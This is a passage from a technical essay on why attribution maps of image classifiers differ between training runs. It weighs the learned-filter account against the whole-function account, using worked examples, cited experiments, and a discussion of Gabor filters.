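A low average can also come from directions that have little effect on the network's predictions. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Raghu and colleagues kept only the 25 directions of a 512-unit layer that agreed best with a second run, and accuracy stayed nearly the same. The other 487 could still differ between runs and lower the average. SVCCA doesn't test whether those directions affect attributions.

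Even a real difference between convolutional layers does not show that the filters are the cause. The output of a second convolutional layer depends both on the patterns its filters detect and on how they mix the feature maps from the first layer. Comparing activations cannot separate these two effects.

### Different filters, same function

The step from different weights to different attributions fails in general, and two filters are enough to see why. Take an image of three pixels and a network that applies two filters, passes each result through a ReLU, and adds the results with head weights $a_1$ and $a_2$:

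$$f(x)=a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1\cdot x)+a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2\cdot x).$$

Suppose two training runs end like this:

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | (−1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| Run B | (1, 1, 0) | (−10, 0, 10) | 3 | 0.2 |

All eight weights differ. On the image (1, 2, 5), the filters of run A give 4 and 3, and the score is 2 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 17. The filters of run B give 3 and 40, and the score is 3 × 3 + 0.2 × 40 = 17. The gradients agree as well:

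$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}&\quad 2\,(-1,0,1)+3\,(1,1,0)=(1,3,2)\\
\text{B:}&\quad 3\,(1,1,0)+0.2\,(-10,0,10)=(1,3,2)
\end{aligned}
$$

The match holds for every image. Run B has run A's filters in the opposite order, with one filter multiplied by ten and its head weight divided by ten. Reordering the filters doesn't change the sum. Multiplying the ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so dividing the head weight by ten cancels the change exactly. A negative factor would not cancel, because the ReLU sets negative inputs to zero.

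*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general form of permutation and positive scaling for a hidden layer of any width. Both operations carry over to convolution because a filter has the same weights at every position. The 32 first-layer filters of the cat-and-dog network described earlier could appear in about $2.6\times10^{35}$ orders without changing any prediction.

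The two runs compute the same function, so Integrated Gradients, exact SHAP, and LIME with the same samples also give them matching maps. Grad-CAM is unaffected too, because if a feature map becomes ten times larger, its importance becomes ten times smaller. This is a special case of what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which gradients satisfy because the chain rule gives the same total derivative however one splits a function into steps. A method can therefore compute its scores from the weights without the scores depending on every detail of the weights. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses the same point to criticize a technique that infers interactions between features from a network's first layer, since two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers.

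A defender of the filter view can reply that real training runs differ by more than the order and scale of their filters. That is almost certainly true, and some theory supports the reply. Nobody knows in general when permutation and scaling are the only changes that preserve a ReLU network's function, but *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that, for suitable fully connected designs, they are the only ones throughout a whole region of weight settings. If two networks in such a region have filters that still differ after reordering and rescaling, they must compute different functions. The theorem does not establish how much the functions differ. They might differ only on images nobody would show the networks, so the attributions still have to be measured.

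### The perceptron and the DenseNet

If learned convolutional filters were the source, a network without any should give steadier explanations. In Watson and colleagues' experiments, the perceptron and the convolutional network scored nearly the same, at 0.067 and 0.065. As with the infected-cell networks and the speech models, this shows that explanations can be unstable even without convolutional filters that vary.

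A weakness of the comparison is that both scores are near the bottom of the scale. The perceptron's maps might differ only slightly between runs while the convolutional network's maps differ greatly, and both could still score about 0.07. The result therefore does not show whether learned filters add to the instability.

One could extend the view to the perceptron by counting each unit's weights as a filter the size of the whole image. The claim would then be that attributions vary because learned weights vary. That is hard to deny, but it no longer gives a reason to treat the filters differently from the rest of the network.

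The DenseNet's score of 0.333 fits the view that the learned filters are the source, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Its explanations were the most consistent of any network, and every run began from the same pretrained filters. The DenseNet also had a different design from the other networks and was trained on X-rays instead of digits. An X-ray map has many more pixels than a 28×28 digit, which may make it harder for the logistic regression to tell the runs apart, and that alone would raise the score. Testing pretraining separately would require training the DenseNet from scratch on the same X-rays or fine-tuning a pretrained network on MNIST.

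The support vector machine's high consistency is also what we would expect on either account. It has no learned filters, and its training problem has a single best solution, so shuffling the data cannot change where training ends. A more direct test restricts only a network's filters and leaves the rest free, as Watson and colleagues did in a network with Gabor filters.

### How alike the first-layer filters are

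The filter view also assumes that runs learn different filters in the first place, and for the first layer that assumption is doubtful. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, compared whole sets of filters by their sensitivity to different patterns. They took small patches from the training images and computed the patches' principal components $u_i$, which for natural images range from smooth shading to fine stripes. For $K$ filters, the energy profile is the list of values

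$$e_i^2=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k\cdot u_i)^2 ,$$

which records how strongly the filters respond, on average, to each pattern.

The energy profiles of VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, correlated across seeds at 0.99 on CIFAR-10, 0.97 on CIFAR-100 and 0.99 on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. Their correlations with the random starting profiles were close to zero, so the agreement came from training. Even a ResNet18's profiles correlated with those of VGG11 at between 0.80 and 0.92.

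To test whether all these networks had found the best filters for recognising objects, Chowers and Weiss trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. The profiles still had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with those from true labels. Networks also did about as well when their first layer kept its random starting filters, so the task does not require the learned profile.

Their explanation is that gradient descent copies the statistics of the images into the filters. For a simple linear convolutional network they derived

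$$e_i=\tilde c\,\frac{\lvert 1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\rvert}{\eta^2\lambda_i^2}\,\lambda_i+\xi_i ,$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how much pattern $i$ varies in the training patches, $\eta$ is the size of each training step, $t$ is the number of steps and $\tilde c$ is a constant. The seed enters only through $\xi_i$, which shrinks towards zero as the starting weights get smaller. Everything else is the same in every run on the same data. The formula assumes that the labels are uncorrelated with individual patterns in the patches, and Chowers and Weiss found it fitted the profiles of ordinary nonlinear networks well.

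This is strong evidence against the idea that each seed leads to a wholly different first layer, but two runs with identical energy profiles can still give different pixel attributions. The profile is unaffected by the order and scale of the filters, as it should be, but it is also unaffected by any rotation that mixes the filters with one another, and such a rotation can change the gradients of a ReLU network. Suppose one run learns the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both sets spread their energy equally over the two pixels, so their profiles are identical. For the input (1, −1), with both head weights equal to 1, the first network has the gradient (1, 0) and the second has (0.71, −0.71).

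Work on individual filters suggests the same thing, though only for one family of networks. In an ordinary convolutional layer, each filter both detects a spatial pattern and mixes all the feature maps from the layer below. A depthwise separable network splits these jobs between spatial filters, which each process a single map, and a separate set of weights, which mixes the maps. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, collected the spatial filters of published networks of this kind and searched for a small set of shapes that could replace them all. They arrived at eight, which resemble blurs, edge detectors and spots with a contrasting surround.

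They then replaced each of the 49,632 spatial filters in ConvNeXt V2 Huge, a large network of this type, with the closest scaled and shifted copy of one of the eight. Without retraining, accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. When they used eight random shapes instead, it fell to 0.09%. In an earlier paper, *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), the same group moved trained spatial filters from one network into another, shuffled them at random across its layers and trained the remaining weights. Accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 86.9% without shuffling.

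If the same few shapes appear everywhere and nearly any arrangement of them works, most of the difference between runs must be in the mixing weights. However, Babaiee and colleagues did not retrain one design from many seeds, and they measured accuracy rather than attributions. The 3.5 points lost in the replacement also show that deviations from the eight shapes carry some information.

### Divergence in the deeper layers

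Training runs differ more in layers further from the input. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights. Accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%. They showed each copy 1,000 test images and measured the distance between each layer's responses to every pair of images, which gave 499,500 distances per layer. The squared correlation between two copies' distances indicates how much of their arrangement of the images they share.

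The copies were highly similar in the first layer, but their agreement fell to 44% by the last. In a second design, with seven layers, it fell to 71%. The decline does not always continue to the end. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, agreement was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and recovered to 84% in the penultimate layer. The figures also depend on the distance measure. With Euclidean distance instead of correlation distance, the 44% becomes 74%.

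Mehrer and colleagues traced most of the difference between copies to how each one arranges images of the same class. When they averaged the responses to each class and compared the ten averages, the copies shared 88% in the last layer. Training for classification separates cats from dogs but puts little constraint on which cats are close to each other. This fits the earlier finding that summaries over a whole dataset change less with retraining than the attribution map of a single photograph.

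Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, confirmed the decline with depth in four larger convolutional networks (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19) on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each layer, they measured how well the units of one run predict those of another under three rules. The strictest allows only a reordering of the units, the next allows rotations and reflections, and the loosest allows any linear combination.

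Reordering alone matched many units. Depending on the network and dataset, the correlation between matched units was 0.72 to 0.83 in the best-aligned layer and 0.20 to 0.29 in the worst. When Kapoor and colleagues first scrambled one run's units with a random rotation, the match almost always got worse, so the runs share individual units and not just a common space. Allowing rotations in the alignment raised the agreement further, and general linear combinations added little more. Much of the difference between two runs therefore resembles a rotation of the units, which energy profiles miss and a ReLU network cannot simply undo.

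The close agreement of the earliest layers should count for somewhat less, because Kapoor and colleagues note that these layers align well even before training, since they do something close to a linear transformation of the image, and that training sometimes reduces the alignment slightly. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with the SVCCA comparison on MNIST, where the convolutional layers differed and only the end of the network agreed. Their results deserve more weight because they cover four large network designs and two photographic datasets, while the MNIST comparison used one small network on digits. In their results, the greatest divergence occurs away from the filters applied directly to the image.

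Both groups found that longer training does not make runs more alike. In Mehrer and colleagues' networks, agreement in the last layer was high after the first pass through the data and fell as accuracy rose. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the alignment appears during the first pass. When they tested 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches and silhouettes, the early layers stayed aligned, but the later layers diverged more than on ordinary photographs. This may matter for LIME and SHAP, which also rely on altered images, although neither group measured attributions.

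A supporter of the view could argue that the source is the filters in deeper layers instead, but that is hard to distinguish from the claim that the whole network causes the variation. A fourth-layer filter in the cat-and-dog network has 1,152 weights, nine for each of the 128 maps beneath it, and what it detects depends on every layer before it.

### Shared and private features

Recent surveys of trained networks have found some features that recur across networks and others that few networks share. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found a set that recurs across the networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites a decade of similar observations in networks with different random starting weights, widths and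 architectures.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, also measured the part of each model's representation that other models don't share. They took 162 vision models, 99 of them convolutional, and recorded how similar 22,248 photographs of objects were to one another in each model's penultimate layer. They broke each table of similarities into 50 dimensions and scored every dimension by how well it matched its counterparts in the other models, with 0 for chance. The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model gave a typical ceiling of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions fell well short of a perfect match.

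Four models in five had at least one dimension in the most shared quarter and at least one in the least shared quarter. Human raters found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Yet the least shared dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarity structure as the most shared ones did, so they are not noise. This supports the premise that equally capable networks can rely on different features. It is weaker evidence about the effect of random seeds, because the 162 models also differ in design, training objective and data.

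*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) isolates the effect of the seed. Its maps of fifth-layer activations, drawn at ten points during pretraining, look markedly different between seeds early on, and the differences persist to the end. The maps illustrate these differences but do not measure them, and the activations reflect the combined effects of the fifth layer's own weights and everything below it.

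## The view that depth, nonlinearity and non-unique solutions are the source

On the rival account, instability comes from the whole trained function, not from one kind of layer. Networks with the same first-layer filters can still differ in the coefficients that multiply those filters in a gradient map. In run A of the earlier two-filter example, head weights of 2 and 3 gave the image (1, 2, 5) a score of 17 and the gradient (1, 3, 2). With the same filters, head weights of 3.5 and 1 also give a score of 17, but the gradient is (−2.5, 1, 3.5), so the most influential pixel is the right one instead of the middle one.

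A varied set of training images would soon tell those two heads apart. Depth and nonlinearity make that harder. For a network with $L$ hidden ReLU layers, the gradient is

$$\nabla f_c(x)=W_1^{\top}D_1(x)\,W_2^{\top}D_2(x)\cdots W_L^{\top}D_L(x)\,a_c .$$

Here $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ (a convolutional layer is a large matrix with many repeated entries) and $a_c$ holds the head weights for class $c$. The diagonal matrix $D_l(x)$ has a 1 for every unit active on image $x$ and a 0 for every unit the ReLU has set to zero. Every layer appears in the product, so a difference in any layer can change the map. A small change in an early layer can also switch units on or off in all the layers after it. Training only rewards the right scores on the training images and doesn't directly constrain the slopes that make up a gradient map.

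### Thirty networks per setting

The main measurements come from Woerl and colleagues, who in 2023 trained sets of 30 networks that differed only in training randomness. They used three network designs and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The ResNet18s trained on Imagenette had similar accuracies, between 87.4% and 89.1%. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of each attribution method's maps, averaged over test images.

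| Method | CIFAR-10, VGG19 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | Imagenette, VGG19 | Imagenette, ResNet18 | Imagenette, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Input gradient | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
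| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, middle layer | 0.61 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.82 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. SmoothGrad here averages Integrated Gradients instead of plain gradients.

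For input gradients, the signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59, so the noise was about twice the signal. This corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.16 to 0.26 between two runs. In one photograph of a golf ball, two networks highlighted areas that hardly overlapped, but Woerl and colleagues chose that example for its large differences. The maps were no steadier for images that the networks classified more confidently.

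SHAP had the lowest SNR in every column. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method highly specific to the features a network uses will also reveal more of the differences between networks. This is plausible, but they treat every attribution method as deterministic, so some of SHAP's noise may come from the sampling that Hwang and colleagues measured separately.

Last-layer Grad-CAM was the most stable method throughout, and the formula for the gradient suggests a reason. In a standard ResNet, the head averages each final feature map over its positions and applies one linear layer. The gradient reaching a map is therefore its head weight divided by the number of positions, with no ReLU in between. A standard VGG19 has a head of three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, and its last-layer Grad-CAM maps were the least stable of the three designs on both datasets. This comparison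 is only suggestive, because the designs differ in other ways. The stability of last-layer Grad-CAM is harder to explain with the filter account, because the final feature maps depend on every learned filter in the network.

Part of Grad-CAM's lead comes from the use of SNR as the measure, because Grad-CAM keeps only positive values. Setting the negative values in pure Gaussian noise to zero raises its SNR from zero to about 0.68. A ResNet also shrinks a 128×128 photograph to a 4×4 grid before the last layer, so Grad-CAM has to estimate only 16 scores.

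Woerl and colleagues ruled out several simpler causes. Training 30 ResNet18s with a slower, more conventional procedure raised the SNR for input gradients to 0.79, still below 1. Replacing ReLU in the Imagenette VGG19s with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape, did not remove the noise either, so the sharp corner in ReLU is not the cause. Changing the type of normalisation layer made almost no difference (0.694 against 0.702).

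### Width, depth, pooling and ReLU

To find out which parts of a design matter, Woerl and colleagues moved to Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing, because training on it takes little compute. They began with one layer of 3×3 filters followed by a linear classifier. Then they varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of filters from 4 to 128, and turned max-pooling and ReLU on or off. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block of a feature map. They trained 20 networks for every combination and measured the SNR of the input gradients.

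| Change to the network | Effect on SNR |
|---|---|
| More filters per layer | Rises, roughly with the square root of the number |
| More convolutional layers | Falls |
| Adding ReLU | Falls sharply |
| Adding max-pooling | Falls by a similar amount |

Averaging could explain the effect of width. If each filter contributes a noisy estimate of the same underlying map, four times as many filters halve the noise. But a layer with more filters is also more likely to contain all the useful ones, so this result does not distinguish between the two accounts.

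Max-pooling separates these explanations better because it has no weights and leaves every filter as free as before. Adding it still lowers the SNR about as much as adding ReLU does, so the freedom of the filters cannot explain the drop. With max-pooling, each output position depends on whichever pixel has the largest value in its block, and that pixel can differ between runs.

The evidence on depth is more mixed. Input gradients were noisier in ResNet101 than in ResNet18 on both datasets, as the results from small networks suggested. But with the deeper network, last-layer Grad-CAM improved from 2.36 to 3.17 on Imagenette, and SmoothGrad and LIME improved on CIFAR-10. Depth seems to hurt most when a method multiplies gradients through all the layers, as the input gradient does.

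Woerl and colleagues do not settle on one mechanism. Their results are consistent both with training amplifying tiny numerical differences and with the runs settling into different solutions.

### Why a linear model is nearly stable

The purely linear networks with one or two layers had by far the highest SNR. The reason is clearest in softmax regression, which has a single layer. Each class $c$ has a weight vector $w_c$ and a score $f_c(x)=w_c\cdot x$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient map for class $c$ is $w_c$ for every image, so two runs produce the same map if they learn the same weights.

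They nearly do, because the training error is a convex function of the weights. If $u$ and $v$ are two settings of all the weights, the error halfway between them is never more than the average of their errors:

$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{u+v}{2}\right)\le\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}(u)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}(v).$$

A convex error surface has no separate valleys, so two training runs that start far apart and process the images in different orders still head downhill towards the same lowest region. Deep networks have no such guarantee. A stack of linear layers can only compute a linear function, but its error is also not convex in its weights, and Woerl and colleagues found noise there too.

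The convex networks also became steadier as their width increased, and Woerl and colleagues infer from this that some noise remained because training stopped short of the exact minimum. Another possible source of noise would remain even with longer training. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that softmax uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class's score changes each score's gradient by $\nabla g(x)$ but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

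In softmax regression, training never touches this shared part. For one image with predicted probabilities $p_c$, and with $y_c=1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others, the gradient of the error is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_c}=(p_c-y_c)\,x,\qquad \sum_c (p_c-y_c)=0 .$$

The updates to the class vectors always add up to zero, so the sum of the vectors keeps its random initial value. Every class map contains an equal share of that sum. Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all weights, would gradually remove that sum.

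Convexity does not guarantee a single solution either. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, and the correct output is their common value. The model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is right whenever $w_1+w_2=1$. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, because the pixels are equal, so the difference between the weights never changes:

| Starting weights | Weights after training | Pixel with more credit |
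|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | First |
| (−0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | Second |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, but they differ in which pixel is more important, only because their random initializations differ. This toy model has no depth, nonlinearity or convolutional filters, so non-unique solutions alone are enough to make attributions unstable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this situation as a theorem about rankings of correlated features. A ranking is faithful if it matches the model's own attributions, stable if it is the same for every good model, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. If good models exist that rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can have all three properties. This is because a faithful ranking must put the first pixel on top for one of the models above and the second pixel on top for the other,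 so it cannot be stable. The solution is to give up completeness and treat the two pixels as tied. The theorem is relevant to images because neighbouring pixels in photographs are rarely identical but often nearly so, though it doesn't estimate how often trained networks disagree.

### Same predictions, different gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved a broader result for binary classifiers. For any such classifier and any unrelated function $g$ that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first. The second classifier's gradient equals that of $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary.

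One dimension is enough to see how this works. Let $x$ run from −1 to 1, and let the label be the sign of the output. One classifier computes $f(x)=x$. The other computes

$$
\hat f(x)=\begin{cases}-1.1-x & x<-0.05\\ 21x & -0.05\le x\le 0.05\\ 1.1-x & x>0.05.\end{cases}
$$

At $x=0.5$ the outputs are 0.5 and 0.6, so both classifiers predict the positive label. But the slope of $f$ is 1, which suggests that raising $x$ favours the positive label, while the slope of $\hat f$ is −1, which suggests the opposite. The two functions have the same sign at every point and opposite slopes on 95% of the interval. The general proof likewise shifts $g$ up wherever the label is positive and down wherever it is negative, which makes its sign match the label without changing its slope, and then joins the pieces near the boundary.

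The theorem applies to raw gradients and does not automatically extend to other methods. With 0 as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score of 0.5 for $f$ and 0.6 for $\hat f$. These scores nearly agree because $x$ is the only feature, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the whole change in output. With many pixels, the method fixes only the total of the scores, and how that total is divided among the pixels can still vary.

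The theorem also proves that such pairs exist without showing that training produces them. In the example, $\hat f$ becomes less confident the further $x$ is from the boundary. Ordinary training would penalise that, because two classifiers that assign the same labels can still have quite different losses when the loss depends on confidence.

Even with confidence matched exactly, maps based on raw scores could still differ. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this by altering a trained convolutional network so that all its raw scores depend strongly on one corner of the final pooled layer. The probabilities stay the same, but the Grad-CAM map can change radically. Woerl and colleagues also used raw scores, so some of the noise they measured may come from a component that all the class scores share and that has no effect on any prediction. Comparing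 the gradient of the difference between two class scores would remove this component.

The alteration was deliberate, and the shared part need not vary much in ordinary training. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why real gradient maps look so orderly if they could be arbitrary. They conjecture that training happens to align the raw scores with the distribution of the images. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, strengthening this alignment made the maps more structured, and weakening it made them less so. If they are right, the data partly determine the shared part.

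Black and colleagues also measured how much gradient maps differ between ordinary training runs, by training 200 networks with different starting weights on each of two image datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, two networks' maps of the same picture had an average Pearson correlation of 0.61, the same as for maps of different pictures from a single network. On photographs of bowel tissue, maps of the same picture from different networks correlated at 0.92, and maps of different pictures from one network at 0.00. Gradients can therefore be unstable on one image dataset and quite stable on another, even when accuracy is similar (about 92% and 93% here).

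### Starting every run from the same weights

If runs reach different solutions because their starting weights differ, giving every run the same start should help. Woerl and colleagues tried this with ResNet18, and the SNR of the input gradients rose from 0.694 to 0.830. (The baseline is higher than the 0.59 in the table, a sign of how much such figures depend on training details.) This corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity between two maps of the same image from about 0.33 to about 0.41.

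Part of that modest rise is an artefact of the shared starting weights. Whatever those weights contribute to every map becomes part of the mean map and so counts as signal in the SNR. In the example with two equal pixels, starting every run from (0.3, −0.1) would give (0.7, 0.3) each time, and the SNR would be infinite even though nothing in the data favours the first pixel.

A rough calculation separates the real gain from the apparent one. Write each map as $m+a+b$, where $m$ is the average over all possible runs, $a$ is the part that a given set of starting weights adds to every run that begins from it, and $b$ is everything else. Let $M$, $A$ and $B$ be their average squared sizes. When the starting weights vary, $a$ counts as noise, and when they are fixed, it counts as signal:

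$$\frac{M}{A+B}=0.694^2\approx0.48,\qquad \frac{M+A}{B}=0.830^2\approx0.69 .$$

Setting $A+B=1$ gives $A\approx0.12$, so the starting weights account for about 12% of the variance between runs. The other 88% remains when every run begins from the same weights. Removing the 12% from the noise would by itself raise the SNR to $\sqrt{0.48/0.88}\approx0.74$. Counting that 12% as signal raises it further, from 0.74 to 0.83, which is about two thirds of the total rise. These shares are approximate because the calculation assumes that the shared starting weights were typical and treats the average SNR as if it came from one image.

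The remaining 88% is also indirect evidence against the filter account. Runs that begin with the same filters should tend to end with more similar ones, as the single printed filter from the two German machines did. If filters were the main source, the noise should therefore have fallen a lot. But Woerl and colleagues did not compare the filters of these networks, so their similarity is an assumption.

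Two theoretical papers explain how initial weights can survive training. When gradient descent updates a first-layer weight vector, it adds multiples of the training inputs, so if a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it never change. More generally, *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that the part of each first-layer weight vector at right angles to the data keeps its initial value. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) points out that the network's output away from the data therefore depends on the random initialization. A gradient map includes slopes at right angles to the data, so it varies with these leftover weights even though predictions on realistic data do not. Adding noise to the training data can limit the leftover weights, but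 it lowers accuracy somewhat.

The effect should be weaker in a convolutional layer, because each filter slides over the whole image, so a black corner does not leave any of its weights untrained. The effect may still occur for fine pixel-level patterns, which vary little in photographs and so give the filters little to learn from.

The 2026 coral study, *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, is an extreme case because its selection of molecules depended more on the starting weights than on the training samples. The networks took only 20 small training steps before scoring the molecules, so their weights had barely moved and the scores largely reflected the random start. Randomly chosen molecules predicted heat stress about as well as the selected ones. These results come from the corrected version of November 2026, which withdraws the conclusions of three earlier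 versions because some networks had been evaluated after a single step by mistake.

Even with the same start, the selections overlapped little, although any two training sets shared 11 of their 12 samples. Many of the 90,579 measurements probably had nearly tied scores, so small changes altered which ones ranked highest. The data were molecular rather than images, and the network had hardly trained, which makes it a poor guide to a fully trained one.

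The best comparison for longer training is by Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained 100 networks for each of three sources of randomness (starting weights, data order and dropout pattern), varying one and holding the other two fixed. They measured the overlap between the highest-scoring features of networks that predicted the same class. On three tabular datasets with small fully connected networks, varying the starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap. With ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the differences between the sources were much smaller. This pattern held for input gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP and a method that covers up parts of the input.

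Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn a similar hierarchy of features in every run, with randomness mainly affecting the final classifier. They present this as a hypothesis because their image and tabular experiments differed in both data and design. A small gap could also arise because any source of randomness is enough to make a deep network diverge fully. That would match the earlier finding that networks disagreed on about a tenth of CIFAR-10 predictions whichever source varied, and would explain why fixing the starting weights helped Woerl and colleagues so little.

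### Disturbing one layer at a time

One experiment seems at first to favour the filter account. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023), Ley, Tang and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on five tables of financial data, varying only the starting weights. They copied each of 24 trained networks up to 100 times, added random noise to one layer of each copy, and averaged the copies' outputs. For each pair of averaged networks, they then measured how many of the five strongest features matched in both identity and sign.

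The effect depended heavily on which layer received the noise. On a dataset of home-equity loans, adding noise to the first layer's biases in 20 copies raised the agreement from about 0.62 to 0.74 and hardly changed accuracy. Noise in later layers brought no improvement on most of the datasets, except German Credit and Adult Income.

This test smooths the explanations, and the gradient formula gives a reason to expect smoothing to work best at the first layer wherever the disagreement comes from. The test therefore doesn't show that the first layer causes most of the disagreement. Noise in the first layer changes which units are active there and in every later layer, so averaging the copies smooths over all the switches $D_1, D_2, D_3$, whereas noise in the third layer leaves $D_1$ and $D_2$ unchanged. SmoothGrad does something similar by adding noise to the input. Locating the source would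 require holding one layer identical across runs while the others trained freely, which Ley and colleagues did not do. Their networks also had no convolutional filters, and their data were not images.

### Which layers to hold still

In both accounts, retraining changes attributions, but the accounts differ on which layers must stay the same across runs for the maps to match.

| Layers identical in every run | If learned filters are the source | If the whole function is the source |
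|---|---|---|
| First-layer filters only | Clearly steadier maps | Little change |
| All convolutional layers, below one linear layer | Close agreement | Close agreement |
| All convolutional layers, below several nonlinear layers | Close agreement | Maps still differ |
| The head only | Maps differ | Maps differ |

The most common arrangement, freezing the whole backbone and training a linear head, can't be used to test one account against the other because both predict that attributions will agree. The filter account predicts agreement because the filters no longer vary, and the whole-function account predicts it because the only part still training is a softmax regression, which is convex and so nearly always reaches the same solution. Small differences could still survive if some backbone features duplicate one another, as the two equal pixels did.

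The informative case is a frozen set of filters below several trainable nonlinear layers. Write $z=B(x)$ for the features that the frozen part computes and $h_c$ for the trainable part. The gradient map is

$$\nabla f_c(x)=J_B(x)^{\top}\,\nabla h_c(z),$$

where $J_B(x)$ holds the slopes of the features with respect to the pixels. This matrix is the same in every run. If $h_c$ is linear, its gradient is a fixed list of head weights. If it contains several ReLU layers, its gradient is itself a long product of weights and switches, and the noise can return. The speech experiments described earlier, with frozen convolutional layers below a trainable transformer, come close to this case, and their attributions still differed substantially between runs. That favours the whole-function account, although a transformer is much larger than the head of an ordinary image classifier.

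## Restricting or fixing the filters by design

If learned filters cause unstable attributions, prescribing the filters' form should help, because it leaves less room for arbitrary differences between runs. Engineers mostly adopted such filters to speed up training or to make networks easier to interpret, so few experiments directly address retraining.

### Gabor filters

For images, the usual prescribed form is the Gabor function. Alekseev and Bobe (2019), in *GaborNet*, use this version:

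$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x'^2+y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\cos(\omega x'+\psi),\qquad
\begin{aligned}x'&=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta\\ y'&=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta\end{aligned}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ give a position in the filter, measured rightwards and downwards from its centre. The cosine draws the stripes and the exponential fades them out. The angle $\theta$ sets the stripes' direction, $\omega$ their spacing and $\psi$ their sideways shift, while $\sigma$ sets how far the pattern extends. With $\omega=\pi/2$, $\psi=-\pi/2$ and $\sigma=1$, angles of 0° and 90° give these 3×3 filters:

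$$
\begin{pmatrix}-0.37&0&0.37\\-0.61&0&0.61\\-0.37&0&0.37\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}-0.37&-0.61&-0.37\\0&0&0\\0.37&0.61&0.37\end{pmatrix}
$$

The left filter is a softer version of the edge detector described earlier. Changing $\theta$ alone changes six of the nine weights together, whereas the weights in an ordinary filter can change independently.

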